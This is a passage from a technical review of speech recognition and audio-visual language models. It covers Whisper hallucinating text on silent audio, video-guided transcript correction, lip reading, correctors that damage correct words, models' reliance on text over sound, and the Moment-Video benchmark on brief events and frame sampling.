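Here h is the original hidden state, B holds the four patterns as rows, and α sets how strongly the formula removes that part. At α = 1, the value used for large-v3, the formula removes it completely. This raises the probability of the no-speech marker on audio without speech, and the software returns an empty transcript if that probability exceeds 0.6.

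The change can also affect transcripts of real speech. A gated version therefore transcribes the audio normally first, and transcribes it again with the projection only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05.

The table compares both versions with WhisperX, a system that detects speech before running Whisper. The first column of results gives the average over three sets of environmental sounds. The other columns cover both the clearer and the harder recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks.

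| Method (large-v3) | Speechless clips yielding text | WER, clearer / harder speech | Speech clips wrongly discarded, clearer / harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper alone | 47.2% | 4.1% / 5.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Projection on all audio | 0.9% | 13.0% / 13.1% | 10.5% / 11.5% |
| Gated projection | 4.1% | 6.2% / 6.6% | 2.9% / 1.4% |
| Speech detection (WhisperX) | 5.2% | 2.7% / 4.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

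Applying projection to all audio nearly eliminates invented text but discards about one real speech clip in ten. The gated version beats speech detection by only 1.1 points on speechless clips and does worse on real speech. Speech detection looks like the better choice for most videos. However, WhisperX's low WER may be partly due to other differences in its software, since Wang and colleagues measured 2.1% for plain large-v3 on the same clearer recordings.

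Aparin and colleagues adjusted values in the encoder instead of the decoder. Large-v3's rate of invented sentences fell from 86.9% to 27.3%, while WER on the clearer LibriSpeech recordings rose from 2.1% to 3.7%. Errors increased far more in Chinese, with the character error rate on one test rising from 9.3% to 59.9%. The added component was probably not trained on Chinese speech.

### Retraining with the same phrases spoken aloud

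Another approach is to train Whisper on speechless audio with blank transcripts, but this can stop it transcribing altogether. When Wang and colleagues retrained the whole decoder this way, its hallucination rate fell to 0.01%, but its WER on real speech rose to 100%. When they retrained only three of the 20 attention heads (the components that control how much weight each earlier token receives) in each decoder layer, the hallucination rate fell from 99.97% to 15.51% and WER rose by less than 0.1 points.

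Zolkepli's solution is to add recordings in which someone actually says the phrases Whisper tends to invent, such as "thanks for watching". The model then has to use the sound to tell whether the phrase belongs in the transcript.

To make these recordings, Zolkepli merged public lists into 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages and kept those that appeared at least twice. Text-to-speech software read them aloud, and an ASR check removed clips in which the phrase was not recognisable, leaving 22,845 for training. The rest of the training data contained silence, noise and music with blank transcripts, plus some ordinary speech. Zolkepli then retrained large-v3 in 33 configurations, each with and without the spoken phrases.

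In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding the phrases reduced invented text on real speechless recordings, and in 32 it improved recognition of the phrases when they were spoken. It also lowered the share of blank transcripts in the training data from 77% to 47%, so the experiment cannot show whether these particular phrases were needed or whether any extra speech would have worked.

The table shows the model that Zolkepli considers the best.

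| Test | Original large-v3 | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Near-silence yielding words (42 clips) | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Real speechless recordings yielding words (4,421 clips) | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| WER on English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% |

The first result is a fall from 26 clips to one, so it is less impressive than it looks. The phrase test used synthetic voices like those in the training data, so some of that gain may not carry over to real speakers. Without the spoken phrases, the same configuration output words for only 15.0% of the real recordings with no speech, but it recovered just 51.1% of the phrases.

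Speech detection has a clear advantage on the 4,421 real recordings because Zolkepli selected ones in which the detector Silero found no speech. Running Silero first would therefore have prevented every invented sentence. Retraining would be most useful for noise that a detector mistakes for speech, which this test does not measure. Zolkepli argues that changing the model itself is safer because some software for running Whisper omits its built-in filter, but a developer using such software can still run a separate speech detector first.

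### Why the words alone are not enough

Suppose the transcript of a chemistry lesson includes "Thank you." A language model that receives only the transcript cannot distinguish a "Thank you" the teacher said from one Whisper produced from the noise of a fan, because the text is the same in both cases.

Context sometimes helps identify invented sentences, such as "Thanks for watching" in the middle of a lesson, but many fit their surroundings. In one of the interviews studied by Koenecke and colleagues, a speaker said that a firefighter or another rescuer might be coming, and Whisper added a sentence about a worker in critical shock. A model asked whether anyone was hurt would have found a plausible but false answer in the transcript.

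*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can detect invented text in Whisper's transcripts of company earnings calls. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score fell from 58.7 out of 100 to 32.8 when it had no human transcript for comparison, and the score of a classifier built for the task fell from 62.8 to 37.7. The calls contain real speech, so the invented words were mixed with genuine ones. Single invented words such as "was" were especially hard to catch.

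Telling the language model to be careful with transcripts may not help. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, found that invented transcripts of silent surveillance footage lowered a model's accuracy by 13.0 points, even with a prompt to treat the text as context and not as ground truth.

The ASR model itself provides better evidence. Jasiński and colleagues trained a small network on Whisper's hidden states, and it scored between 62 and 66 without a human transcript, compared with 23.6 for Whisper's own confidence measures. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) likewise found that a simple classifier could often predict bad transcripts from a decoder's internal state. A plain transcript doesn't include this internal information, so any warning has to come from the ASR software before the text reaches the language model.

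## Correcting the transcript, or giving the model the sound

A developer with an unreliable transcript can have a language model correct it, or can give the audio-visual model the sound instead. Both methods remove some errors and introduce others.

### Using the video to correct the text

Television series are hard for ASR software because characters talk over each other and use unusual names. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Recognition on TV Series with Video-Guided Post-ASR Correction*, used the video to supply context that the ASR software lacked. Their method has three steps:

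1. An ASR model transcribes a clip.
2. VideoLLaMA2, an open audio-visual model, answers two questions about the clip: which show it comes from, and what happens in it.
3. GPT-4o receives the transcript and both answers, with an instruction to correct only obvious recognition errors.

In a clip from *Friends*, the ASR model wrote "Joey Tribbyany", and GPT-4o changed it to "Joey Tribbiani". In another clip, GPT-4o changed "a be hi hat" to "a beehive".

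The researchers tested the method on 1,013 clips of about half a minute each, using four ASR models that they had fine-tuned on other clips from the same collection. As a control, GPT-4o also corrected the transcripts without any information about the video. The table shows the WER at each stage.

| ASR model | Raw transcript | Corrected without video | Corrected with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 29.2% | 29.3% | 25.4% |
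| HuBERT | 26.4% | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| WavLM | 29.8% | 29.5% | 23.6% |
| Conformer | 22.7% | 22.1% | 21.0% |

Without the video, GPT-4o barely changed the WER, so nearly all the improvement came from the added context. The improvement ranged from 1.7 points for the most accurate ASR model to 6.2 points for the least accurate. Even the best corrected transcripts had about one error for every five words. In the *Friends* clip, GPT-4o fixed the names but left "get you to worder for fitting", which was presumably "get you to wardrobe for a fitting".

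GPT-4o has probably seen cast lists and plot summaries for well-known series, but no such material exists for a school chemistry lesson. In a trial on 100 clips, asking VideoLLaMA2 only about the show and its background, or only for a detailed description, worked almost as well as asking for both. The description-only result is more encouraging for ordinary recordings, although a description of a *Friends* clip may be enough to identify the show.

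Yang and colleagues measured only WER, not whether the corrected transcripts led to better answers. If the method mostly repairs names, it could help question answering more than one would expect from the WER, because much of the harm that transcript errors do to question answering comes from wrong names.

### Adding a lip reader

Yang and colleagues tried AV-HuBERT, which recognizes speech from lip movements as well as sound, but its WER on the television clips was 78.3%. Faces in a series vary in size and sharpness, and the speaker is often off screen.

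Lip reading works much better when the camera stays on the speaker's face. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DualHyp, which transcribes the sound and the lip movements separately, so noise in one can't distort the candidate transcripts from the other. Whisper large-v3 produces five candidates from the sound, and a lip reader called BRAVEn produces five from the picture. A small language model, TinyLlama, then writes a final transcript from all ten.

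For one sentence, Whisper's candidates correctly included "going into the den" but ended with errors such as "talk it around". The lip reader missed "the den" but produced "turn things around", and TinyLlama combined the two correct parts.

An extension called RelPrompt indicates to TinyLlama which candidates to rely on. Two small networks label each 0.4-second segment of the audio and of the video as clean, noisy or mixed, and TinyLlama receives these labels with the candidates.

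Kim and colleagues tested the system on LRS2, a collection of short clips of British speech from the BBC. They added music, other voices and everyday noise to the sound, and covered, blurred or pixelated parts of the picture. For the last column of the table, they added random noise to the sound and covered half of the picture sequence with an object.

| System (figures are WER) | Both clean | Picture damaged | Sound damaged | Both damaged |
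|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (sound only) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| BRAVEn (lips only) | 26.9% | 36.5% | 26.9% | 39.7% |
| Language model correcting Whisper alone | 2.6% | 2.6% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| DualHyp | 1.9% | 2.1% | 11.5% | 14.2% |
| DualHyp with RelPrompt | 1.9% | 2.0% | 9.9% | 13.2% |

Damaging only the video made almost no difference, since Whisper's candidates were still good. When the sound was damaged, DualHyp made fewer than half as many errors as Whisper, and it kept most of that advantage when both were damaged. Correcting Whisper's candidates without the lip reader improved results in noise by only 1.2 points, because the right words were often missing from all five candidates.

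Whisper and the lip reader tend to fail on different words. With both inputs damaged, an editor who could always pick the correct words from all ten candidates would reach a word error rate of 4.5%, compared with 13.7% using only Whisper's five. DualHyp's 14.2% is a large improvement on Whisper but still far above the 4.5% possible with the same candidates.

These results may be better than a user would get, because the researchers trained and tested the system on the same kinds of artificial damage. DualHyp also needs an accurate lip reader. In a test on four other languages with background voices, it improved on Whisper in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. In French, where the lip reader's own WER was 81.7%, DualHyp raised WER slightly, from 46.8% to 47.9%.

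*Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers* (2026) reports that almost all the audio-visual speech recognisers it tested did better with only the sound on new clips chosen to resemble LRS3, a standard lip-reading benchmark. In lessons with a shared screen, or surveillance footage with tiny figures, there may be no lips to read.

### Correct words that get changed

A language model that corrects transcripts can also replace correct words, or replace an error with a more believable one. In one of DualHyp's failures, the speaker said "the best bat hotel in town". The candidates included "bath hotel" and "bad hotel", but TinyLlama wrote "bistro", which was in none of them. A reader would have noticed something wrong with "bad hotel" but would have no such reason to suspect "bistro".

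WER can hide this kind of damage. If a 100-word transcript has ten wrong words, and a language model repairs six of them but spoils four others, WER falls from 10% to 8%. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, separate the two effects with this formula:

Reduction in WER = (R − D + I₁ − I₂) / N

R is the number of words repaired, D the number of correct words damaged, I₁ and I₂ the numbers of inserted words before and after correction, and N the number of words spoken.

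The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash correct two kinds of transcript, its own first draft and the output of a separate ASR model. It corrected them once from the text alone and once with the recording as well. The table shows the share of initially error-free transcripts in which it introduced at least one error.

| Recordings | Own draft: text only | Own draft: with sound | ASR transcript: text only | ASR transcript: with sound |
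|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian science sentences (synthetic voices) | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

Without the sound, Gemini changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". It also changed a misspelled "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin", but the speaker had named oxiconazole, a different drug. With the sound, it got both right and also corrected "see you soon" to "seizure".

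With the sound, Gemini also missed some errors that it fixed from the text alone. For example, it corrected the drug name "forxa" to "forxiga" when it had only the text of its own draft, but left the error in place when it also had the sound. On medical dictation, the two methods lowered WER by almost the same amount, 0.9 points without the sound and 0.8 with it, even though one introduced errors into far more transcripts that had been correct.

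The two conditions also used different instructions, so the sound may not explain the whole difference. However, the text-only instructions were stricter about leaving doubtful words alone, so the prompt is a less likely cause of the damage. Some of the "errors" in the medical set are only spelling differences, such as "post operative" for "postoperative".

Other models did not follow the same pattern. Voxtral, an open model, seldom changed anything when it had only the text, and adding the sound did not consistently reduce the damage. Even with the sound, GPT Audio introduced errors into 21.3% and 31.4% of the correct transcripts in two of the three sets. Developers therefore need to count damaged words for the model they use.

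Correction is riskiest when the transcript is already good, because it has few errors to fix and many correct words that an edit could damage. In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026), unrestricted correction raised the word error rate on clear audiobook recordings from 1.8% to 2.4%, and on another set of recordings 64% of the edits were harmful. In *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) survey five families of methods for improving speech recognition output and rate correction the least robust, at low to medium.

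One way to limit the damage is to ask the language model whether a transcript contains an error before asking for a correction. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first simply asked language models to correct transcripts, and found that the models often introduced more errors than they removed. In one case, a model given the transcript "where is the nist hotel" apologised for being unable to answer the question instead of correcting it.

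Their alternative leaves a transcript unchanged if GPT-4o finds no error. Otherwise, GPT-4o locates the suspect word, analyzes its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding candidates and chooses one. If the result fails a final check of its format and reasoning, the software keeps the original text. On LibriSpeech audiobooks, the method lowered WER by up to 0.3 points for clear recordings and up to 1.1 for harder ones. In Mandarin, it lowered the character error rate by up to 1.1 points, from 5.2% to 4.1%.

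The number of inserted words rose slightly in every audiobook test. GPT-4o also did all the checking without access to the recording, so the method cannot detect a word that makes sense but that nobody said.

### Direct audio input in noise

Direct audio input rules out transcription errors, but the model can still be wrong about what people said.

Two tests in noise gave opposite results. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which received the audio directly, with a pipeline in which Whisper large-v3 transcribed the speech for a language model closely matched to the one inside Qwen2.5-Omni. Direct audio did better at every noise level, and its rate of exactly correct answers was an average of 5.5 points higher across the seven noisy conditions.

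*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested models with other people talking in the background, and the Whisper pipelines held up better than every model that took the sound directly. When the other voices were as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell from 90.4% to 80.2%. A Whisper pipeline lost only 2.6 points on the same task and went from 2.0 points behind Gemini to 5.6 ahead. The paper attributes this to Whisper's large and varied training set. Whisper may have less of an advantage in Korean, but the Korean test also used a different task, noise and models, so language is only one possible explanation for the difference in results.

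A model that takes audio as input can also get the gist right and a detail wrong. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a speaker in a noisy recording asked for rap music. The model recognised a request to play music but filled in "rock". Whisper had transcribed "rap" correctly, so the pipeline could use the right word.

### When the sound and picture disagree

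None of those tests included video. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMA-Bench, which measures whether models use the sound when the picture suggests a different answer. The researchers selected 658 short YouTube clips in which a visible object makes the only important sound, such as a ringing church bell. They made a second version of each clip with the soundtrack of another, so a video of a bell might be paired with the sound of a dog barking. For every clip, a model had to choose the class that best described the picture and, separately, the class that best described the sound.

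The table gives accuracy for five of the eight models they tested, plus a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that they fine-tuned.

| Model | Picture question: matched | Picture question: mismatched | Sound question: matched | Sound question: mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 95.3% | 60.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9% | 94.1% | 59.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9% | 83.7% | 57.4% | 14.6% |
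| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7% | 58.7% | 46.6% | 25.2% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4% | 36.1% | 36.1% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, fine-tuned | 94.7% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 79.8% |

Accuracy on the sound question fell sharply for all eight models when the picture no longer matched the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni and VideoLLaMA2 also lost about 20 points on the picture question. The Gemini models lost few points on that question, presumably because they made little use of the sound.

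The scores on matched clips can also overstate how well a model hears, because it can often guess the sound from the picture. When Chen and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with silence, Qwen2.5-Omni still named the missing sound in about half of the clips. The paper gives both 46.6% and 54.4% for this result, but by either figure the model did at least as well as it did with the real sound.

False text did even more harm than a false soundtrack. When the sound and picture matched but a wrong caption came before the question, such as "Vehicle" for a clip with no vehicle, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 37.8% on the picture question and from 46.6% to 12.0% on the sound question. Captions differ from transcripts, but the language model receives both as text, so a bad transcript could plausibly override clear evidence in the same way.

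Training can fix much of this. Chen and colleagues made ten mismatched versions of each of 1,207 matched clips and trained Qwen2.5-Omni to answer both questions correctly. Its accuracy on the sound of mismatched clips rose from 25.2% to 79.8%. With silent clips, it now gave the "correct" sound only 16.2% of the time, so it had largely stopped guessing from the picture.

The fine-tuning did not solve every conflict. With a false caption, accuracy on the sound question rose only to 28.6%. When the researchers added 10,000 irrelevant text tokens after the question, the fine-tuned model scored 28.4% on the sound question, below the original model's 34.8%.

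Fine-tuning also didn't help the model tell whether a sound and picture belong together. On the matching task in another benchmark, AVHBench, it scored 49.6% both before and after training, about the same as guessing. *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* (Sudheer, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for VideoLLaMA2 on AVHBench. Three ways of aligning the sound and picture in time changed how readily the model said yes or no, but its accuracy stayed near chance.

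### How the sound gets lost

A model might miss a sound because its audio encoder didn't recognise it, or because the language model didn't use what the encoder supplied. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second explanation.

In one test, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B described the picture and sound of 250 ordinary clips and 250 clips with a soundtrack from an unrelated video. Another language model compared the descriptions with reference captions and scored them for accuracy about the sound. The average score was 60% on ordinary clips and 23% on mismatched ones.

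The researchers then used a technique called the logit lens. A language model normally turns a list of numbers into a word after its final layer. The researchers applied this step early, to the numbers at each audio token's position. This produced words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. On mismatched clips, these words scored 61.4% for covering the real sounds, while the descriptions scored only 23%.

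Those two scores are not strictly comparable, because the higher one measures whether the correct sounds appear among the decoded words, while the lower one also penalises descriptions for invented sounds. Still, the researchers found cases in which the model represented a sound internally but its description left it out. MiniCPM-o 2.6 had a larger gap, 75.4% against 22.1%, and VideoLLaMA 2.1 had a smaller one, 59.9% against 34.1%.

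The paper's abstract places this sound information in the "intermediate layers", but its detailed results show that readable words emerge mainly in the last five layers. The picture's effect is strongest at about the same depth. Selvakumar and colleagues tested this effect by blocking the model's access to the video tokens in nine neighbouring layers at a time while it wrote its answer. This time, they asked the model only what it could hear.

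On mismatched clips, blocking the video in the final layers improved the audio score by about 50% in relative terms, bringing it close to its level on ordinary clips. This is good evidence that the picture interferes with how the model uses the sound, because the sound had not changed. The improvement was also large in VideoLLaMA 2.1 but smaller in MiniCPM-o.

Blocking the video in these layers is not a practical fix, however, because it lowered the score for describing the picture by about 40%. A system would also have to know that the picture was misleading before blocking it, and models are poor at judging whether sound and picture match.

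Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training, since developers often build these models from ones that handle only pictures and text. They gave such a model, Qwen2.5-VL, the same video without sound, along with the beginning of Qwen2.5-Omni's answer. Of the tokens Qwen2.5-Omni used to describe sounds, 85% were among Qwen2.5-VL's top three predictions. This probably overstates the role of the picture, because Qwen2.5-VL could also use the preceding words. After "the sound of a", for example, "helicopter" is easy to predict if there is one on screen.

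A later study, *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, gives a more favourable picture of how models use sound. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) examined nine models on clips with labelled sound events and calculated how much the video, audio and text positions each added to the model's score for each word in a caption. Video contributed most overall. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, audio contributed more than video to only 5% of words for the source of a sound, such as "baby", but to 19% of words for the sound itself, such as "crying".

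When sound and picture showed different events, most of the models relied more on audio than on video for words describing the heard event. The two studies are compatible because a model may often fail to name an unseen sound, yet rely on the audio when it does name one. Both studies mainly concern sounds such as engines and sirens, so they are weaker evidence about speech.

### When speech and text disagree

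Models that receive sound usually also receive text, such as earlier messages, captions or an old transcript. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) tested whether models follow the speech or the text when the two contradict each other. The test did not include video.

Billa took 57,602 short recordings in eight languages and changed one detail in each transcript, such as "three cats" to "five cats". The model received the recording, the altered transcript and a question with two possible answers, one matching the speech and the other the text. The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and told the model to answer from what it heard. Billa then calculated the share of answers that followed the text:

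Text dominance ratio = T / (T + A)

T is the number of answers that matched the text, and A is the number that matched the audio. The ratio was 16.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 23.2% for GPT-4o, 48.8% for Ultravox and 63.2% for Qwen2-Audio.

With the recording and no transcript, Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 92.7%, so trouble recognizing speech does not explain these results. To check whether the models were bad at following the warning, Billa replaced each recording with Whisper's transcript of it. The models then had to choose between two texts, with the same information about which was reliable. Gemini followed the wrong text in only 1.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%, so the same words had much more influence as text than as sound.

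For this control, Billa included only recordings in which Whisper had transcribed the crucial detail correctly, which excluded 6.7% of them. A real pipeline would also have to cope with Whisper's errors, so the control does not show that a transcript is ten times safer in practice. When there was no conflicting text, Gemini did better with the sound (97.2%) than with Whisper's transcript (93.9%), while GPT-4o did worse with the sound (92.7% against 96.2%).

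The size of the problem also depends on the language. Gemini followed the false text in 8.1% of English cases but 31.8% of Chinese ones. With the transcript-based control, the rate stayed below 2% in every language.

Billa tried different prompts with Gemini on the English and Japanese recordings, where the original prompt gave a ratio of 19.0%. Calling the transcript "deliberately corrupted" reduced the ratio to 3.8%, and telling the model to ignore the transcript completely reduced it to 7.9%. Asking the model to transcribe the speech before answering raised it to 33.0%. Warnings about the transcript suit a test in which it is always wrong. In ordinary use most of a transcript is right, and a model told to distrust all of it would lose much of the transcript's benefit.

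Training had a drawback too. Billa fine-tuned the language model inside Ultravox on conflicting examples, which lowered Ultravox's ratio from 49.4% to 25.5% on types of conflict absent from the training data. But its accuracy with the recording alone fell from 80.1% to 56.3%. Fine-tuning the component that connects the audio encoder to the language model raised the ratio to 75.9%, with a similar loss of accuracy.

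Newer models have replaced most of those in the MMA-Bench and speech-versus-text tests, so the exact rates may no longer apply. The tests are still useful for checking whether a current model has the same weakness.

### Which remedy for which fault

Correcting the transcript with context from the video is most useful for names and specialist terms, while lip reading helps when speech is noisy and the speaker's face is visible. Both methods can replace an obvious error, or a correct word, with a plausible mistake. Letting the language model check its corrections against the recording can reduce that risk in some models, but not all.

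A model that receives the audio directly does not have to rely only on a faulty transcript for what someone said. But it may recognise a sound and still answer from the picture or nearby text. Supplying both the audio and an uncorrected transcript is therefore risky, because the model may follow the transcript even where it is wrong.

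## Moment-Video: events that fall between frames

Suppose a pupil in the chemistry lesson knocks over a beaker and nobody says who did it. A model may infer from the sound of breaking glass that something happened, but only the frames show which pupil did it, and the model receives just a sample of them.

### The chance of catching an event

With uniform sampling, the chance of catching an event depends on how long it lasts and how far apart the frames are. If the frames are g seconds apart, and an event lasting d seconds starts at a random time, the chance that at least one frame lands in it is:

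P = min(1, d/g)

This is because the time from the start of the event to the next frame is equally likely to be anything from 0 to g seconds. A frame falls within the event only if that time is shorter than d. The chance of missing the event is 1 − P.

At one frame per second, a half-second event has a 50% chance of appearing in a frame. If a system spreads eight frames over a 44-minute video, the frames are 330 seconds apart and the chance falls to 0.5/330, or about 0.15%. To be certain of catching the event, the system would need a frame every half second, or 5,280 frames.

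Sampling is more likely to miss necessary information when a question depends on several events. Counting four half-second events at one frame per second requires a frame from each. If their timings are independent, the chance of that is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

One frame may not be enough to identify an event, since a still picture of a hand above a beaker doesn't show whether the hand is moving up or down. To guarantee two frames within an event, the gap between frames must be at most half the event's length, so a half-second event needs four frames per second.

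### Questions about brief events

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer questions that depend on such events. It used 1,000 videos, with one question for each, from seven domains: AI-generated video, screen recordings, nature, industry, games, human activities and animals. Half the videos last about eight seconds or less, and the longest lasts just over nine minutes.

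There are four types of question:

- Occurrence (135 questions) asks whether something brief happened, or what changed.
- Counting (472) asks, for example, how many times a volleyball player hit the ball.
- Action description (308) asks for a detail of the event, such as which button someone clicked.
- Reasoning (85) asks about the result of an event, such as how many objects remain after some have fallen.

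The annotators chose the event before writing the question, and two people checked that the rest of the video did not reveal the answer. In one game clip, the researchers masked an ammunition counter because its drop from 30 to 27 showed that a character had thrown three throwing stars. They also excluded videos that viewers could understand only with sound or subtitles. The benchmark therefore tests how a model uses pictures, with no transcript to help or mislead it.

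For 300 of the questions, the researchers marked the start and end of every event needed for the answer. The 609 events had a median length of 0.54 seconds, and 87.7% lasted at most one second. Half of these questions depended on two or more events.

For each of the 236 multiple-choice questions, a model answers once per option, with the options shuffled each time, and must be right every time, so random guessing on a four-option question would succeed about 0.4% of the time. The other 764 questions are open-ended, and a language model grades each answer against a reference answer. In a check of one model's answers, the grader's verdicts matched those of human judges about 97% of the time.

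Some questions still contain clues to their answers. Six models that received no video scored between 3.4% and 14.6% overall, and one of them got 26.6% of the multiple-choice questions right. The overall scores are far below those on Video-MME without video.

### Who scored what

ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro scored highest of the 34 models tested, at 39.6%. None of the 27 open models reached 25% in the main test. People answered 84.3% of a 200-question subset correctly, though they watched the videos rather than sampled frames.

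Counting was the hardest task for most models. Seed-2.0-Pro got 31.1% of the counting questions right, compared with 47.1% for action description and 50.4% for occurrence. If a model misses even one of four hits, its total is wrong.

Seed-2.0-Pro's lead depended on how its software prepared the video. In the main test, the Seed models used ByteDance's default processing, and Liu and colleagues could not see how many frames this supplied. Most other models received one frame per second. When the researchers gave Seed-2.0-Pro one frame per second, up to 64 frames, its score fell to 24.0%. The smaller Seed-2.0-Lite rose from 31.3% to 33.1% and overtook it. The main ranking therefore compares combinations of model and sampling method, and is weaker evidence of which model best uses the same frames.

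### What more frames change

The researchers tested the effect of sampling directly by giving four models the same videos and questions at different frame rates. The table shows the share of questions the models answered correctly.

| Model | 1 frame per second | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 36.2% | 37.0% | 34.9% |
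| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 27.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 11.4 points between one and five frames per second, then dropped 2.0 points at eight. The drop is 20 questions out of 1,000 and may be chance. The levelling-off is consistent with the length of the events, because at five frames per second an event of median length already contains two or three frames. Higher rates add frames from events the model already receives and capture few that it would have missed.

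The Qwen models gained much less, but the test also favoured them less. They received at most 64 frames per video at the lowest rate and 128 at the others, while the Gemini models used Google's video processing. At 16 frames per second, 128 frames cover only eight seconds. For any video longer than 16 seconds, the Qwen models received the same number of frames in the last two columns.

A second comparison avoids this problem by using only videos short enough to stay within the limits at both one and eight frames per second. The effect of the higher frame rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 improved from 17.1% to 31.8% on 299 such videos. On sets of 200, Qwen3.6-27B gained 7.5 points and Gemma 4 31B gained 6.0, but Qwen3.5-27B gained only 0.5 and InternVL3.5-30B lost 2.5.

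Raising the frame rate also adds fewer tokens for a short clip than for a long video. Google counts 66 tokens per frame at low resolution, so going from one to five frames per second would take the 20-minute chemistry lesson from about 79,000 image tokens to 396,000.

Long videos were the hardest in this benchmark. Seed-2.0-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each correctly answered one of the 21 questions about videos longer than three minutes, and Qwen3.5-27B answered none correctly. Qwen was limited to 128 frames per video, so its frames were at least 1.4 seconds apart in those videos and it would have missed most half-second events. But 21 videos are too few for a reliable estimate, and their questions may have been harder in other ways.

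### Missing evidence and unused evidence

When a model gives a wrong answer about a brief event, the frames it received may have lacked the information needed to answer (missing evidence), or they may have contained it and the model still got it wrong (unused evidence). Supplying more frames or selecting different ones only changes which frames the model receives, so it helps with missing evidence but not necessarily with unused evidence.

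Checking whether a frame falls within an event is not enough to tell the two apart, because the frame might be unclear, or might show a ball in the air without showing which way it was going. Liu and colleagues therefore had two reviewers examine the frames that five models had received for the 300 annotated questions. The reviewers were given each question and its correct answer, and judged whether the frames contained enough evidence to answer the question.

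| Model | Answerable at 1 frame per second | Accuracy on those | Answerable at 8 frames per second | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 of 300 | 38.5% | 253 of 300 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69 | 34.8% | 291 | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69 | 31.9% | 291 | 31.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69 | 29.0% | 278 | 25.5% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 69 | 30.4% | 278 | 21.2% |

At one frame per second, the sampled frames showed enough to answer fewer than a quarter of the questions. At eight frames per second, the four open-weight models received enough frames to answer 278 to 291 of the 300 questions, but they answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of these correctly. GPT-5.4 had fewer answerable questions because it could receive at most 50 frames per video.

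Sampling more frames per second changed the causes of Qwen3.6-27B's errors but only slightly reduced their number. At one frame per second, the model gave 226 wrong answers, and the frames were insufficient in 179 of those cases. At eight frames per second, it gave 208 wrong answers, and the frames were insufficient in only nine.

At one frame per second, the model also correctly answered 21.4% of the questions for which the frames showed none of the necessary evidence, compared with 31.9% of those for which they showed enough. Most of its correct answers at that frame rate could therefore have come from context or guesswork.

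The reviewers probably judged too many questions answerable, since evidence is easier to find in a set of frames when one already knows the answer. A better test would have asked people to answer from the same frames without knowing the answer. However, people scored 84.3% from the full videos, so hindsight is unlikely to explain most of the gap. For 43 questions, three of the models received every source frame, so no frames were lost to sampling. Of these questions, Qwen3.6-27B answered nine correctly, InternVL3.5-30B five and Gemma 4 31B thirteen.

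The models do use some of what the frames show. Removing the frames that contained the critical events cut Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on the 300 questions from 30.7% to 15.7%. The model also uses frame order for some tasks. Shuffling the frames lowered its accuracy on counting questions from 21.4% to 11.0% but left its accuracy on occurrence questions almost unchanged. A model can detect that a ball was hit even when the frames are out of order, but it needs the right order to separate one hit from the next.

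Models were also poor at identifying when the critical events happened. Three models had to give the start and end time of each event, and the best had an average F1 score of 14.6 out of 100, even though about 97% of the events contained at least one of the frames it received. The scoring was strict: a predicted time 0.2 seconds too late for a half-second event counted as wrong. The models were 12.8 to 15.6 points more accurate on questions for which they located every event, but each model had at most 30 such questions.

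None of these tests shows where in the model the evidence is lost. The visual encoder may fail to represent a small, fast movement, or the language model may fail to use a movement that the encoder represented. The first problem would call for a better encoder, and the second for training the language model differently.

### Movement that no single frame shows

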